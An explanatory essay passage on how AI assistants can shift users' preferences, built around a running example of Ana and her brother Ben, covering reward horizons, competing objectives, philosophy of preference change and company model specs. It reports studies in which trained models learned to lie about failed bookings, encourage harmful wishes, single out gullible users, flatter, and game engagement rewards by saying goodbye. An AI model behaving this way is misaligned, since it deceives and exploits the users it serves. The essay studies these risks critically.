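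Training with a short horizon cannot reinforce some kinds of influence because they take too long to work. If it takes 20 exchanges to convince Ana that Ben is selfish, training on conversations of ten exchanges will never reward the assistant for convincing her.

It can also make influence less worthwhile, as in the takeover example, by ending the count before the gains outweigh the losses. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for long horizons. Their theorem applies to settings with a finite number of situations, no chance events and only two cognitive states. The person begins in the first state, moves to the second only if the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and can never go back.

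The theorem compares two long-run averages. The first is the best score per step that the system could earn without ever causing the change, judged by the old preferences. The second is a score per step that it could earn after causing the change, judged by the new preferences. If the second is higher, every policy that maximises real-time reward causes the change when the horizon is long enough, because any reward lost in causing the change is fixed, while the total advantage grows with every step.

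If Ana's new preferences are permanent, the takeover example meets these conditions, with averages of 10 and 0. If her old preferences return whenever the assistant steps back, as Bob's do, the theorem doesn't apply, but the sum above still gives the same answer. The theorem also doesn't give the length of time required. A change that lost 1,000 points at first and then gained 0.1 a week would take about 192 years to make up the loss, so no assistant would have a practical incentive to cause it.

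The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a short horizon can hide the drawbacks of influencing users. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a click today but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that optimizes one recommendation at a time will choose the clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon will not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

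An assistant that interprets messages could face the same choice. Suppose Ana rates a careful reading of Ben's text 5 and a dramatic one, in which he is plotting to sell their mother's house, 8. If she gets the dramatic reading, she learns the next week that it was wrong and rates everything the assistant tells her 1 from then on. An assistant that maximizes her rating over one week picks the dramatic reading. One that maximizes her total over two weeks starts with the careful reading, because that can earn at least 5 + 5 = 10, while starting with the dramatic one earns 8 + 1 = 9.

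A longer horizon removes the incentive to be dramatic, but a horizon longer than two weeks creates the incentive to take over. With these invented numbers, a horizon of exactly two weeks would just about avoid both. No one knows the corresponding numbers for a real user, and they would differ between kinds of influence.

A short horizon also doesn't help once someone has changed. Suppose Ana is exhausted one week, hands over her messages on her own initiative, and finds she likes it. An assistant trained on single weeks would never have started the takeover, but it now scores +10 for keeping the job and 0 for giving it back.

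It can be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose one video at a time, but it chose the one it predicted would lead to the most watching over the whole session. Suppose a company deploys such a system, records what people do, retrains the predictions on those records, and repeats. Each round of predictions reflects how the previous round's choices affected what people watched next. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process eventually produces the same result as training with a long horizon. They add that real predictions are often inaccurate and that users and content keep changing, so it is uncertain how close real systems come to that result.

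### What a rating rewards

How the model applies to a chatbot depends on what counts as a step. In the usual training, a rater judges a complete reply after reading it. If each token (a word or piece of a word) is a step, the rater judges in the state of mind the reply has just produced. If each reply is a step, training has a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues offer both interpretations and warn that neither fits exactly. In both, a reply can earn a better rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out something awkward, because all of these can influence the rater before they give a score. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve users' well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that such sycophancy is not a rare accident.

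Personalisation may strengthen the effect. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people each spent a few minutes discussing a topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with a version of GPT-5. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for one side and to be either extroverted or introverted. People found it more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it argued for their opinion. Matching their personality made little or no difference, except that introverts rated the introverted assistant as less competent and trustworthy.

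An assistant trained on such ratings would score higher by agreeing with each user. It could adopt Ana's opinion of Ben or persuade her to adopt its own. Eder and colleagues randomly assigned the assistant's opinion and compared it with what people had thought beforehand, so their result is direct evidence only about the first method. But if people like an assistant that agrees with them, one that has changed their minds should also get higher ratings.

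### Models trained on simulated users

A team that included two of the same researchers tested what happens when a language model trains on feedback that it can manipulate (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. A separate copy of the model stood in for the users and gave the replies a thumbs up or down, except that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated the advice on risky choices. After each round, training made replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the rejected ones less likely.

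| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie that it had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took it |
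| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The setting closest to the takeover example is the advice on risky choices, where the user is undecided at first. What the model says early on affects what the user does, which then affects how the user rates the rest of the conversation. In the therapy setting, users already wanted the harmful thing, so the model was exploiting a preference more than creating one.

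Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users willing to reward harmful support. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions, and gave them harmful support and everyone else proper advice. In the main version, the descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without such an obvious clue.

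Two attempts to prevent this had limited success. In the therapy setting, adding standard safety examples reduced the harm only a little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting it mostly replaced one deception with another. The model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

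The trained models often scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. With the added safety examples, some models scored better on these tests but were still harmful in the therapy setting. An average over ordinary prompts can easily miss behaviour that a model shows to one user in fifty.

The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can find these strategies when the feedback rewards them. It can't show how often real people give such feedback, because the researchers designed the simulated users to give it. They call the setting with risky choices unrealistic. The models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the conversations lasted one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the models behaved no worse. So the paper doesn't confirm the prediction that longer horizons make influence more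 attractive.

### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has since published results from training on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

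They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot. The version with a small weight on hearts got 9.7% more of them than the version with no weight, and the version with a larger weight got 28% more, or about 1.28 hearts per thousand messages instead of 1. The gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively, and the chatbot became noticeably more cheerful.

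The version trained hardest on hearts also started to say goodbye too often. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In this version, the share of replies with that word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. It sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's messages were unclear.

This crude trick probably didn't change what anybody wanted, although Han and colleagues did not measure that. It does show that training on real reactions can produce behaviour the developers hadn't asked for. They could spot it because a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye is obviously faulty. If the chatbot had instead learned to make people slightly more pleased with its advice about their relatives, the extra hearts would have looked like success.

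Meta has also trained chatbots for engagement, meaning how much people use them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tested each new public version on randomly chosen users for seven days, and seven of the eight versions increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them.

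Engagement was the goal, but the training did not maximise it directly. Most of the reward came from paid annotators' judgements of which of two replies was more engaging. Predictions of whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs up only helped to select training examples. One version scored unusually well with the reward model, but engagement among active users was 2.9% lower by Meta's measure, so the team began to limit how far each version could move toward higher predicted scores.

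### Nobody trains on months of Ana's life

The takeover example is unrealistic if taken literally, because no one trains an assistant on half a year of one woman's messages to her brother. Nie and colleagues take a fixed stretch of conversation and train the model only on its next reply. The hearts that Han and colleagues used were attached to single messages. When Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, it neither strongly rewarded nor discouraged replies that took over a user's decisions. None of this rewards an assistant for something it did months earlier.

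The objection doesn't rule out influence that is rewarded immediately, such as flattering Ana or taking her side. It also doesn't rule out an assistant that keeps a job she has already handed over. Nie and colleagues train on single replies, but they judge each version by a week of engagement and use the resulting conversations to train the next. By the argument about YouTube, repeating this could favour behaviour that raises engagement within the week, even if training on single replies would never produce it. If each step in the takeover example were a day instead of a week, constant takeover would score 10 × (7 − 2) = 50 in a seven-day test. Whether a week is a short horizon depends on how quickly people change. With only eight public versions to compare, however, this selection is far weaker than training a model directly on its score.

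Training also doesn't need to follow Ana herself. An assistant can learn from thousands of other people which replies please someone who is tired, does most of the caring and resents a brother. It can then use its memory to identify Ana as such a person. A stored profile makes it easier to treat her differently from other users, as the model in the therapy experiment did with its 2%, though it doesn't lengthen the horizon. Williams and colleagues warn that a model with a memory feature could learn from someone's feedback to behave harmfully with that person alone. They expect the problem to be worse if companies train a separate model for each user.

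Han and colleagues want to extend their method to long-term measures such as retention, engagement and trust, but they report that retention is much harder to predict from individual replies than hearts are. The published evidence comes mainly from one company, whose AI characters are for entertainment and companionship, not for writing to relatives. To judge how much this evidence applies to Ana, we would need to know which user signals her assistant's developer trains on, over what period it adds them up, and which measures it uses to decide whether a new version replaces the old one.

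## Which of a user's preferences an assistant should serve

In March, Ana would have scored 26 weeks of takeover at −260, but by the end of those weeks she would score them at +260. Anyone building an assistant to do what she wants therefore has to decide which of her preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding, which they call objectives. The table applies each one to the same 26 weeks.

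| Objective | Whose scores count | Verdict on the takeover | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ana's in each week, as she is that week | Take over (240 against 0) | Rewards changing her if the change pays off later |
| Final reward | Ana's at the end, applied to every week | Take over (260 against 0) | Allows any influence that leaves her satisfied |
| Initial reward | Ana's at the start, applied to every week | Leave her to write (0 against −260) | Can hold her to preferences she has outgrown |
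| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the assistant | Leave her to write, if she would not have changed | Gives up on improvements that only the assistant could bring |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ana's in each week, with no influence on her allowed | Leave her to write | Forbids good influence too |
| Myopic reward | Ana's now, for the next step only | Leave her to write in March, take over in October | Ignores every later effect |
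| Privileged reward | One chosen set, such as her most informed preferences | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, each with a veto | Leave her to write | Often allows only inaction |

Real-time reward lets the person living through a week judge that week. Final reward relies on hindsight, which is often wiser, but it favours even a one-week takeover, because by the end of that week Ana has changed and would give it +10.

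Natural shifts reward is harder to apply, since nobody can see what Ana would have wanted without the assistant. Suppose there is a chance *p* that by some week in summer she would have tired of writing to Ben anyway and welcomed a takeover. The expected score for taking over that week is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10,

which is above zero when *p* is more than one half. The assistant should then take over even if the real Ana still objects, because this objective counts only the Ana who never had an assistant.

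In this model, a person's cognitive state includes beliefs, so a ban on influence would stop the assistant from telling Ana about the free weekend carer if the news would change what she wants from Ben.

Carroll and colleagues tested the eight objectives on five small examples and marked each result as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD had no results marked undesirable, mostly because they led the system to do nothing.

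### Held to an earlier preference

Initial reward protects Ana in the takeover example only because the scoring starts in March. Suppose a developer first records her preferences in October, when she already likes having the assistant write everything. Every week of takeover then scores +10, even if she decides after Christmas that she wants to write to Ben herself, so taking over is still the best-scoring policy.

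Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Recording her preferences again every few months might not end it. If the takeover keeps her in her October frame of mind, she will again say she wants it to continue. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user named Charlie, who at first approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

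An assistant that maximizes initial reward can also push people away from the preferences this objective is meant to protect. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition urges him to write. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the younger Derek would have approved. Similarly, Ana may have wanted in March to be the daughter who manages everything alone, and an assistant could keep serving that wish until she became ill.

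### When every set of preferences has a veto

ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every set of preferences θ that the person could come to have scores it at least as high as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ,

where EU is the expected total score and π₀ is the policy of never intervening. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that no other passing policy can beat for one set of preferences without doing worse for another.

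If the assistant takes over for *k* weeks, the total score under Ana's March preferences is −10*k*. Doing nothing scores 0, so the policy passes only if *k* is 0.

The veto still allows some help. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook and the teacher that Taylor might become disagree about which career is better but agree that staying undecided is worst, so an assistant may encourage either career. Similarly, if Ana would score a weekly reminder to ring Ben at +2 in March and +1 in October, the assistant may remind her.

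But every set of preferences that some policy could produce has a veto, including preferences Ana never acquires. Months of flattery could turn her against Ben so thoroughly that she would score the reminder below zero. Under ParetoUD, those possible preferences can block the reminder even if nobody ever flatters her. The more ways the model includes for a person's preferences to change, the more vetoes there are.

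Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That question is sensible for a new product, but it is less help to Ana, who is exhausted and wants an answer tonight. Inaction also has drawbacks for her.

Their most important example suggests that no objective of this kind can be right in every case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more. The scores in her case are the same as in the case of Bob, whom a system turns into a conspiracy theorist. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but an objective that depends only on the scores has to treat them alike. The cases differ because exercise is good for Diana and the conspiracy theories are false, and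 the scores include neither fact.

### Whether lost wants still count

Philosophers have long discussed which facts beyond the scores might matter. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers the idea that a rational person should care equally about all parts of their life. This would mean that desires they no longer have should count as much as desires they will have later, which few people can believe. Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. For example, someone may want to swim this evening only if they still feel like it then, so they lose nothing if the feeling passes.

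Some of Ana's wishes in March probably mattered only for as long as she had them. She wanted company at weekends, for example, and if she now enjoys quiet weekends, that wish has lapsed. Her wish to stay close to her brother was different, because in March she would not have said that she wanted this only for as long as she cared about it.

The philosopher Richard Brandt gave a good reason for not always obeying such wishes. A boy of six may want, unconditionally, to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, but at fifty he has no reason to go if the idea bores him. Parfit's account partly handles this problem, because it lets people discount a past want that rested on a value judgement they now reject. But Ana may have rejected her earlier judgement because of a slanted account of Ben. Her March wish can be useful without binding her, because its disappearance is a reason to ask what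 caused the change.

People sometimes ask others to hold them to an earlier wish. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise never to, even if he begs. Carroll and colleagues describe a smaller case in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later orders fast food. Siding with the earlier Alice is easier to defend than siding with the earlier Ana, because Alice asked her assistant to do so. Still, most people would probably want her to have some way out, perhaps after a day's delay.

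Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a compromise in which a person takes a weighted average of what they value at different times. If March has weight *w* and October has weight 1 − *w*, a week of takeover scores

−10*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 20*w*.

The assistant should take over if March gets less than half the weight. This makes the disagreement precise but doesn't settle it. Carroll and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to choose the weights in practice.

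### Wanting to want something

Ana uses the assistant whenever Ben writes, though if asked, she might say she would rather not. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) made such conflicts central to what a person is. People have wants, and they also want some of those wants, and not others, to guide what they do. Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wishes not to act on the craving, and a willing addict, who has the same craving and is happy to act on it. An assistant that served only Ana's habit would treat her as a willing user when she may not be one.

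The eight objectives can't easily express this because, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, their model lets people score what the system does but gives them no direct way to score a change in their preferences. In the model, Ana can say that she dislikes a takeover, but not that she dislikes the prospect of coming to like it.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a want about a want is just another want. If the assistant can change what Ana wants from Ben, it can also change what she wants to want, and by October she may be glad not to need her brother. Frankfurt later answered that people can stop questioning a want once they are satisfied with it and have no wish to change it. His answer doesn't help here, because Ana, once flattered, is satisfied with what she wants.

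John Christman's reply in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) is more useful. He argues that a want is a person's own only if they would not have resisted its development had they been paying attention to it. Ana would have to look back over the months of advice, see what the assistant told her and what it left out, and accept that her mind changed for those reasons. This stronger form of reflective endorsement covers how a want arose as well as the want itself. It still relies on her judgement in October, but she can base that judgement on more than her current mood.

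### Wants that adjust to what is available

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people stop wanting what they can't have, without deciding to and often without noticing. This differs from deliberately training oneself to be content, and from learning that the grapes really are sour.

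Elster suggests telling adaptation from learning by seeing what happens to the preference when the option comes back. Suppose Ben takes a job ten minutes from their mother's house. If Ana immediately wants him at weekends again, she had probably only adjusted to his absence. If she still prefers to manage alone, she may have learned something about him or about herself. The test isn't perfect, since by then she could also be too hurt to want him back.

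Not everyone is suspicious of adapted wants. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that it can be rational to follow them. A widower who stops longing for his wife's company and comes to enjoy his garden has not made a mistake, and telling him that his contentment doesn't count would be cruel and patronising. The same goes for many people who build good lives around an illness or disability.

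This objection shows that adaptation alone doesn't discredit a want. But the widower's garden didn't cause his loss, whereas the assistant may have helped create the circumstances to which Ana adapted. If its advice made her cold, and her coldness drove Ben away, her later contentment without him is poor evidence that the advice served her.

### What a better informed Ana would want

Another answer is to serve the preferences Ana would have if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly about them. Roderick Firth's ideal observer (1952) knows everything. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that AI should follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, such preferences are privileged rewards.

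On this view, an assistant should not treat Ana's anger at Ben as settled if she doesn't know that he has used up his leave. That seems right, but knowing everything would make Ana a very different person, who might not care about what matters to her now. Peter Railton (1986) answered this problem by asking what the informed person would want their actual, less informed self to want. A fully informed Ana could recognise that the actual Ana is tired and needs a weekend off more than she needs a perfect understanding of her brother.

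The harder problem is finding out what a person's ideal self would want. Carroll and colleagues argue that a developer would need either a correct model of all the ways people's feedback misrepresents what they want, or a way to put people into the ideal state and ask them. Developers have neither. An assistant that overruled Ana in the name of her ideal self would be following its developer's guess about her. The safer use of the idea is to tell her about Ben's leave and let her decide. This makes her somewhat better informed without anyone having to predict what she would want with perfect information.

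Some philosophers think people's interests don't depend on their preferences. Objective list theories, which Parfit discusses in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and the development of their abilities, are good for people whether or not they want them. Ana's estrangement from Ben would then be a loss to her even if she rates it 7 and never regrets it. These theories also explain why Diana's case differs from Bob's.

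The standard objection is that such lists are paternalistic, and that something can hardly be good for Ana if she wouldn't care about it under any conditions. A list could also be wrong about her, since closeness to Ben would not belong on it if he were violent. Parfit suggests a combined view, in which what is good for someone is to have the things on the list and also to want them. A modest version for an assistant would use the list to decide when to raise a concern. If a user seems to be losing something that most people value, such as sleep or a relationship with a sibling, the assistant should mention this before helping her give it up. It should not arrange a reconciliation that she hasn't asked for.

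### Judging how a change came about

Several of these accounts suggest that how a person came to want something matters as well as what they want. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. By that standard, Ana's 7 would justify almost anything. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a nudge can manipulate people into approving of it, and suggested requiring their approval both before and after. That test is safer, but like ParetoUD it would rule out some changes that people couldn't have appreciated in advance.

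It may be better to look directly at how an assistant shaped a user's preferences. Suppose two assistants produce the same visible result. By October, Ana has stopped asking Ben to come every second weekend, no longer gets upset when he cancels, and rates the outcome 7. One assistant coached her toward patience by telling her about his leave, reminding her of his offer for August, and suggesting she ask what he could manage. The other flattered her into avoiding him by telling her that she was the strong one, deserved better than excuses, and owed him nothing.

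| Question | Coached toward patience | Flattered into avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Was the influence open? | Yes, if the assistant told her what it was trying to do | No, she saw each compliment but not the pattern |
| Could she resist it? | Probably, since she could dispute the advice | Less easily, since it seemed to be her own view |
| Did it work through reasons? | Mostly, since it gave facts about what Ben could do | Hardly, since praise of Ana is no evidence about Ben |
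| Can she undo it? | Mostly, though the missed weekends are gone | Only in part, since Ben may have stopped trying |

The four questions separate the cases well, but none is sufficient alone. Secrecy is central to many accounts of manipulation, but disclosing an influence doesn't guarantee that people can resist it. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment, telling people about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its effect on them.

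Reasons can mislead as well. The flattering assistant could truthfully list three cancelled visits and omit August, so the question has to cover what the assistant left out. Condemning every influence that works through feeling would also be too strict. A photograph of Ana and Ben as children isn't an argument, but few people would object to it if it reminds Ana of something she cares about.

A permanent change isn't always bad, either. If Ana learns that Ben has been taking money from their mother, she can't unlearn it and shouldn't want to. It matters more whether her earlier choices remain open. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) describes how an assistant can close them by accident. A traveller says that a more distant airport is fine if it saves at least $100. The system stores this as a preference, and the traveller keeps accepting the flights it suggests. Each acceptance strengthens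 the default without showing that it still suits the traveller. Long and Chilton propose letting users see and edit their stored preferences, and occasionally asking whether they want to keep them. Ana's assistant could remind her that she asked it in June to write all her messages to Ben, and ask if she still wants that.

The coach could also fail if its developer had decided that reconciliation is good for people and trained it to steer every user toward patience without saying so. The result might be kind, but the influence would be hidden, and Ana would have no chance to object to its aim. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that pushes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Even a coach that is open and reasons well could be wrong about Ben, who might take advantage of Ana's patience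 for years. The four questions help to show whether the change was Ana's own, but not whether it was good for her.

### The five conditions of Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to combine concerns like these in one formal proposal. They accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and ask what limits that influence should have. They criticise ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes its test. In their scheme, the system must meet five conditions while trying to improve the user's well-being, which includes satisfied preferences and objective aspects of a good life.

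| Condition | What it requires | What it would mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system should not create lasting conflict between immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values | Relief tonight should not undermine her wish to be a good sister |
| Reflective endorsement | The person should not reject the course of events when looking back | In October she should not wish that things had gone differently |
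| Bounded influence | Preferences should not move too far or too fast from a baseline | Her wish for Ben's visits should stay fairly near where it would have been otherwise |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences should not grow | She should not become more wrong about why he cancels |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep options open | It should not help her cut contact while she is still wavering |

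Epistemic integrity is the clearest of the five. Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). In the earlier example, one-sided information raised Ana's probability that Ben was avoiding the problem from 50% to 77%. If he wasn't, her error rose from 0.5² = 0.25 to 0.77² ≈ 0.59. The condition covers only facts, so she could still decide that a brother with no leave should try harder.

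Two of the other conditions would also permit the flattering assistant. Kanwal and Tran judge reflective endorsement by the person's preferences at the end of the period, so the assistant passes if the flattered Ana is content in October, as it does under final reward. Their inner coherence condition measures how much the layers of a person's preferences conflict. Ana can end that conflict by making time for Ben or by ceasing to care about him. Kanwal and Tran clearly prefer that practical goals change to fit deeper commitments, but both outcomes count as success under their formula.

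Bounded influence should catch the flattery, but it is difficult to formulate. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between the preferences expected with the assistant and those expected under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran set two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step.

Suppose Ana would keep rating Ben's visits 8 without the assistant, but with it her rating falls steadily to 4 over 26 weeks. The weekly gaps between the two ratings add up to 54 points. If the whole drop happened in the final week, they would add up to only 4, although a sudden drop seems more worrying than a gradual one. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit δ to control the speed of change, but as written it caps the size of the gap, which reaches 4 in both cases. To control speed, it would have to limit how much the gap grows from one week to the next.

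The baseline is also a choice. Kanwal and Tran suggest little or no intervention for some purposes and a human tutor for education. For family advice, it might be a sensible friend. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's preferences are already changing in a harmful direction, as in addiction, and they leave others to specify the limits and most of the measures. The conditions are more useful together, since flattery that meets the conditions on coherence and endorsement is likely to fail those on facts or options.

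### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Companies that sell assistants have had to guide their models without a settled theory. Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of how it should behave. The document tells Claude to consider what users are asking for, their deeper goals, the standards they haven't stated, their right to make decisions about their own lives, and their well-being. Well-being here means long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests, and Claude should care about it without being paternalistic or dishonest. Under the document's guidance, whether reliance is acceptable depends partly on whether the user would endorse it on reflection, and Claude should not flatter people or try to make them rely on it more.

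This resembles several of the philosophical answers and leaves the balance between them to the model's judgement. Askell and colleagues say that someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. By the same reasoning, if Ana asks an assistant to make a message less harsh, it should keep the sentence about March, or at least tell her if it cuts that sentence.

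The takeover is harder to judge because in October Ana asks the assistant to write everything, says she is happy with this, and is making a decision about her own life. Her deeper goals and long-term flourishing may conflict with this request. How the guidance on reliance applies would depend on what counts as reflection. Ana will say yes if the assistant merely asks whether she is content, but her answer may mean more if it first reminds her of what she wanted in March.

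OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The company's October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a version organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new version also explains how a model should use conversations and memories to work out what people want. This could help Ana if the assistant remembers what she wanted in March and notices that her wishes have changed, but it could hurt her if the memory consists mostly of her complaints about Ben.

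OpenAI had already added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant to a 2025 version of the Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Ana's request in October is one such case. Both companies' documents describe how they intend their models to behave, but a model's behaviour can differ, as Askell and colleagues say.

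### Whether anyone can measure this

Researchers can at least measure whether preferences change. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes 83,024 ratings of everyday preferences, which people gave before a planned life event and again two weeks after it. It counts an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings tied to it moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

Some of that movement may be noise. If each rating independently had a 10% chance of moving that far for no lasting reason, about 11% of events would count as changing preferences when nothing had changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that developers should follow some changes in moral preferences and ignore others, depending on why they happened. There may be more reason to follow an answer someone gives after considering all the information than one the same person gives in a hurry, but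 the rating alone doesn't show how they reached it.

Finding the cause requires a comparison with people who had no assistant, or a different one. That comparison works for groups but not for Ana alone. Averages can also hide an assistant's influence. If it made half its users warmer toward their relatives and the other half colder by the same amount, the average wouldn't change.

For one person, the best available evidence would probably come from combining several weak tests. In March, Ana could write down what she wants from Ben, which changes of mind she would welcome and which would worry her. In October, she could reread that note alongside a record of what the assistant told her about him and what it left out. She could then go a few weeks without the assistant, talk to Ben herself, and answer the same questions again. If she still preferred distance, for reasons she had allowed for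 in March, it would be hard to say the assistant had imposed the preference on her. If she started to miss him, that would suggest her contentment had depended on the assistant.

Few people would go to this trouble, and the record would contain a lot of private information about Ben. Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. A grammar checker needs none of this, but an assistant that remembers its users and writes to their families every day might reasonably have to offer it.

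## What the assistant owes the other person

Ana's assistant could meet every standard for serving her and still wrong her brother, Ben. He didn't choose it and can't change its settings or switch it off, yet it has softened what she tells him, left out parts of what he tells her, and offered her theories about his character. The record that would help Ana work out how the assistant changed her mind would also be full of Ben's texts, kept without his permission.

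### Four claims

Ben can reasonably expect that nobody will deceive him, that his messages will stay private, that summaries and advice will represent him fairly, and that he will know when he is talking to a machine. Ana, the assistant and the company that provides it can let him down in different ways. Software may not be capable of having obligations, so the assistant's "duty" here means a standard of behaviour that its developer should train it to meet.

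| Ben's claim | Ana should | The assistant should | The provider should |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | Send him nothing false, whoever wrote it | Add no falsehoods, and refuse to help with harmful ones | Not sell features for deceiving people |
| Privacy | Share only what she needs help with | Not reveal his messages to anyone else | Limit what it stores, who can see it and what it trains on |
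| Fair representation | Mention what counts in his favour | Keep his qualifications, and present guesses about him as guesses | Test for distorted summaries, and keep the originals within reach |
| Knowing when it's a machine | Tell him before the assistant answers for her | Never pose as a person | Label automatic replies |

The claim against deception applies most strongly to Ana, because the messages go out under her name. She doesn't owe Ben an account of everything she feels, so she may send a softened message. But if the assistant adds that she has been thinking about him all week when she hasn't, she is responsible for the falsehood once she sends it.

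Privacy depends more on the provider. Few would blame Ana for showing Ben's texts to her friend Carla and asking for advice. But Carla forgets most of what she reads and keeps no searchable copy, while the provider may keep one. Ana can decide what to paste into the assistant, but only the provider controls what happens to it afterwards. Ben's texts also describe their mother's falls, so she has a claim to privacy too.

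Representing Ben fairly is mainly the responsibility of the assistant and its provider, because Ana can't see what a summary has left out. Fairness can also conflict with Ben's privacy, since pasting in more of the thread helps the assistant judge him fairly but gives the company more information about his private life. A sensible compromise is for the assistant to ask only for the fact it lacks, such as whether he has offered other dates.

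### The covert triad

Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, use the term "covert triad" for a couple's exchange that an AI helps to shape when only one partner knows about it. The other partner experiences a conversation between two people. They build on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued that adding a third person to a pair makes mediation, alliances and concealment possible. On their account, AI is a tool when it only fixes spelling, but becomes a third party when it interprets the partner, weighs the situation and proposes what to say and why.

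The study analysed 131 public items from 2023 to 2026: 55 Reddit posts, 41 videos, and 35 essays and news stories. Users described their own practice in 62 of these, and 26 came from partners on the receiving end. The rest were commentary, journalism, advice, satire and promotion.

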